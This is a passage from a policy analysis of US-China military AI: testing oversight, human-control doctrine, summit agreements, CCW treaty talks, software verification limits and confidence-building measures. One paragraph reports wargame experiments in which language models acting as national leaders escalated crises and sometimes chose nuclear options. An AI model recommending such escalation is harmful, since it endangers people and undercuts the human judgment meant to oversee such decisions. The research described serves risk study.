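The PLA has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and no Chinese auditor reports publicly on its test staff. Outsiders don't know who approves a Chinese autonomous weapon, what checks it must pass, or whether anyone can waive them.

The limited evidence available is mixed. Xi's July order to test under realistic conditions does not show that units did so, and the Chinese experts' complaints about missing test standards date from 2020 to 2022. Tsinghua's contract for virtual targets shows that the PLA is buying at least some test equipment. The party's control over the use of force concerns loyalty and would not reveal a faulty image classifier.

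If the PLA had halved its own test staff in 2025, people outside China might not know. So people who want both countries to slow down cannot show that Chinese engineers are more careful, and US officials cannot show that they are less careful. The contract notices that researchers have collected could help a little by showing whether purchases of test ranges, simulators and evaluation software are keeping pace with purchases of the systems themselves.

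### How much can be traced to rivalry with China

Rivalry is easiest to see in the policies on human control. The targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI, and Hegseth and Trump both used competitors to justify faster adoption. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said for years that the United States might have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if rivals did. The published parts of these texts do not cite a specific Chinese weapon as a reason for the policies. "Adversaries" also include Russia, which has already used drones that appear to choose their own targets.

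The loss of test staff is less closely connected to competition with China. Hegseth cut the testing office seven months before he released his AI strategy, and gave efficiency and savings as the main reasons. The Pentagon told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review of redundancies. The administration would probably have cut the office even without Chinese competition. But Hegseth also complained that the office slowed the delivery of weapons, and competition makes delays more worrying, so the rivalry may have made the cut easier to defend.

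Neither explanation fully accounts for what happened to responsible AI. Its council lapsed under Biden, and although his officials cited China when they launched Replicator, nobody has shown that they neglected the council because of China. Understaffed offices tend to put new and urgent work first, and generative AI created a lot of it.

On this evidence, rivalry with China has had more effect on what the Pentagon wants machines to do than on cuts to the staff who check them. The two changes still compound each other, because a doctrine that expects more autonomy needs more testers and the Pentagon has fewer. Chinese planners can also read GAO's staffing tables, and a smaller test office will look like haste to them whether Hegseth meant to move faster than China or to save $300 million.

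## Attempts to agree on limits

In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the only specific limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing. Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, but neither side has published its terms. At the United Nations, most countries want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia have done the most to prevent one.

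### The nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, six months after their governments' first official talks on AI. They also called for prudence in developing military AI generally. The nuclear commitment required little of either country, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

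Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons covers the decision to launch but not the warnings and advice that come before it. If software mistook a satellite image for a missile launch and recommended retaliation, a president with ten minutes to choose could accept the recommendation and still comply with the statement, because a human made the decision. Biden and Xi also did not define human control, explain how anyone would check it, or extend it to conventional weapons.

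There is some evidence that military advice from AI could be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 experiment escalated early on, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 experiment with 12 newer models had similar results. These models are now old and simulations differ from real crises, but the experiments are a reason to care about what software recommends as well as what it may launch.

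The statement binds only two of the nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have recently given similar assurances, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch decision, and they think automation might tempt a weaker state that was losing ground.

Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement since Trump returned to office.

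### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump's first meeting with Xi in his second term, in South Korea in October 2025, was mainly about trade. His visit to Beijing in May 2026 added the goal of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase was as much about politics and economics as about the military balance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The Beijing meeting touched only lightly on AI, and neither government mentioned it in its public account, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out.

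The governments made more progress in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met his Chinese counterpart at the United Nations and said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI problems. Days later, Xi said at the White House that AI development must always stay "under human control". Trump had already written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

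The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" and the Chinese version uses "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident or specifies whether the channel covers the armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. So far the most prominent American in these talks has been the treasury secretary, who has no authority over military operations.

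Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the result that Bessent gave on television the next day. In the first, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

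The two versions differ greatly. The second would let a general order an attack and leave a swarm to choose every target, and both countries probably comply with that already. The first could rule out much of what the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine foresees, in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, unless monitoring counts as involvement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

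The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the nuclear statement because it covers major operations, which include nuclear strikes, but its form is weaker. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could put it in writing there.

Unofficial contacts have lasted longer than official ones. Scholars and former officials from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security. They can try out ideas that neither government wants to propose first, though neither government has to act on them.

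### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands held the first international summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final text and China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed the declaration. Of the 85 countries that took part, only 35 signed, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

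All these texts were voluntary, so refusing to sign was mostly a political message. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, argued that Washington feared that international rules would erode its lead and did not want to write standards with countries such as China. China has not joined the American alternative either, a voluntary declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and that more than 50 countries have endorsed.

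### The United Nations and Geneva

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and large majorities have supported action on autonomous weapons. Its first resolution on the subject passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and its second a year later by 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. But the 2024 resolution did not order treaty negotiations, because a few states, "notably the United States", opposed them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations, but such votes do not oblige any country to negotiate.

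The detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have most often used the consensus rule to stop treaty talks.

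The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent the three years to September 2026 working on possible elements of an agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This is close to the American definition and far broader than the one China proposed in 2018, which left out any weapon with an off switch. China belongs to the group, so it has gone along with the broader wording for now. But the text is provisional, and under the group's rules no part of it is agreed until members agree on the whole.

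The convention's members met on 16 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate binding rules by 2028. The United States instead proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, as KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account is the most detailed. A clear majority had backed the seven countries' plan, but by Thursday evening every operative part of it was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included an instruction to members to "negotiate, by consensus,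 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the second phrase was gone.

The members agreed on this version on 21 November. Over the next two years, government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Her description is reasonable, since the members had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing to draft an instrument on them. But Russia or the United States can still veto the result.

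China's position is less clear. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 countries that wanted new law, but with the note "on use only", because China would still let states develop the weapons. The press and campaigners blamed the United States and Russia for the outcome in November. As long as those two countries block a treaty, China can support the talks without finding out how strict a treaty it could accept.

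Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN secretary-general must call a conference open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. An autonomous weapons treaty without them might still make such weapons less acceptable, but it would not limit the US or Chinese armed forces.

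### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control inspectors have usually checked physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. The two sides did not have to trust each other because both could rely on the same measurement.

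An inspector cannot establish by examining a drone that it will always wait for human approval before attacking. Suppose China and the United States agreed to require such approval, and an American inspector examined a Chinese drone and found that its software complied. That evening, a technician could load a different version from a memory stick or change one setting, and the drone would look the same. The inspector could use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the drone was running the approved software at the time of the inspection, but not that it would still be running it the next day or that other drones were running it too.

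Reading the code would not settle much either, because modern targeting software depends on neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can yet reliably work out from their contents. Researchers are trying to do this, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the current methods do not give evidence that all experts would accept. Any inspection good enough to be useful would also teach the inspector how to fool the system, so neither military would allow it.

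A limit on autonomy restricts something outsiders cannot see, although they can see that a craft is uncrewed, how big it is and where it goes.

### Which Cold War agreements compare

The treaties that cut nuclear arsenals are a poor model for limiting military AI, because they covered missiles, launchers and large radars that satellites could count. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, and China never joined it.

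The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a much closer parallel to a ban on autonomous targeting. It prohibits weapons that are small and easy to hide, and whose development is hard to tell from civilian work, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Violations of a promise not to use autonomous targeting would also be hard to detect.

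Other Cold War agreements were meant only to stop accidents from turning into wars. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from colliding or threatening each other at sea, and in 1988 they promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. These agreements are the fairest comparison for military AI today because they did not limit either side's weapons, and each side could see for itself whether the other complied.

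### Proposals that avoid inspecting code

Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control itself, partly because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They see these measures as more realistic for now.

**Rules for encounters** between uncrewed craft would be the most direct successor to the 1972 agreement. In December 2016 the Chinese navy picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and kept it for several days. No crew was at risk, and the dispute stayed small. If each side had hundreds of armed craft, the governments would need to settle how close a drone may come to a crewed ship, how it identifies itself, what it does when it loses contact with its operator, and whether shooting one down counts as an attack. The existing US–China rules on encounters, from 2014, were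 largely written for craft with someone on board to answer the radio.

Giving notice of tests would also be simple. If China told the United States that it would fly 500 drones off Fujian on a given morning, American software and its users would be less likely to mistake the exercise for an invasion. Radar would show whether the flight matched the notice. Simulated tests would stay secret, but nobody could mistake them for an attack.

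The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which would let one side explain that a drone had malfunctioned. It would help only if the other side answered and believed the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline that worked only when relations were good would be of little use, so having a duty officer who must always answer would matter more than the equipment.

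Under shared testing standards, each country would test its own systems by a common method and keep the results to itself. Chinese specialists have complained that the PLA lacks such standards, so the idea might appeal to them. American officials could object because better tests would give China better weapons, but a Chinese missile battery that can distinguish an airliner from a bomber is safer for everyone. The Pentagon recently cut its own test office, which weakens its position to propose such standards.

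Limits on targets and places go further. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Investigators could sometimes detect a breach from wreckage, as they did after the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia, but only after someone had died. A ban on armed uncrewed craft in a defined stretch of sea would be the easiest limit to check. It would have to cover remotely piloted craft too, because they look the same as autonomous ones from outside. It would also conflict with Admiral Paparo's plan to fill the approaches to Taiwan with uncrewed craft, so it is one of the limits least likely to win American support.

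### Would China cheat, and would talks freeze the US lead?

Americans who oppose talks often argue that China would sign an agreement and then carry on in secret. They are largely right about a limit on autonomy, because a state could keep human approval switched on for years, as promised, and switch it off on the first day of a war. The United States could do the same, which is why Chinese officials might not trust the limit either.

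The argument is much weaker against confidence-building measures. If a Chinese drone breaks an encounter rule, the crew of the American ship it approaches knows at once, and the United States can stop observing the rule too. China would gain little by secretly breaking a promise to give notice of exercises, because the exercises would be visible. It could abuse a hotline by lying about an accident, but it can already lie without one. When each side does what it expects the other to do, even modest signs of restraint can change the outcome, though they cannot help if a lead is worth cheating for.

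The other common worry is about the American lead. Americans who think the United States is ahead may fear that rules would hold it back while China caught up, while Chinese planners who hope to "overtake on the curve" may fear that the same rules would lock China in second place.

Which country would lose more from an agreement depends on what it limits. A cap on the number of small drones would hurt China more, since its factories can make far more of them. Limits on targeting software would probably hurt the United States more, because it has already used Maven at scale in a war. An agreement could in theory combine the two, but only the drones could be counted, so China would have to trust the United States to comply with the software limits. A hotline or rules for military encounters would not change either country's advantages.

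Nuclear history suggests that the leader's reluctance to accept limits can fade. In Fujimoto and Benz's account, the United States first tried to lock in its advantage by building more weapons. Arms control began only after most of that advantage had gone and both sides' efforts to gain a new one had made deterrence unstable. If military AI follows the same course, Washington will become more willing to accept limits as China catches up. But in the formal models, close and hostile rivals also cut the most corners, so the two governments could be most willing to negotiate when racing is most dangerous.
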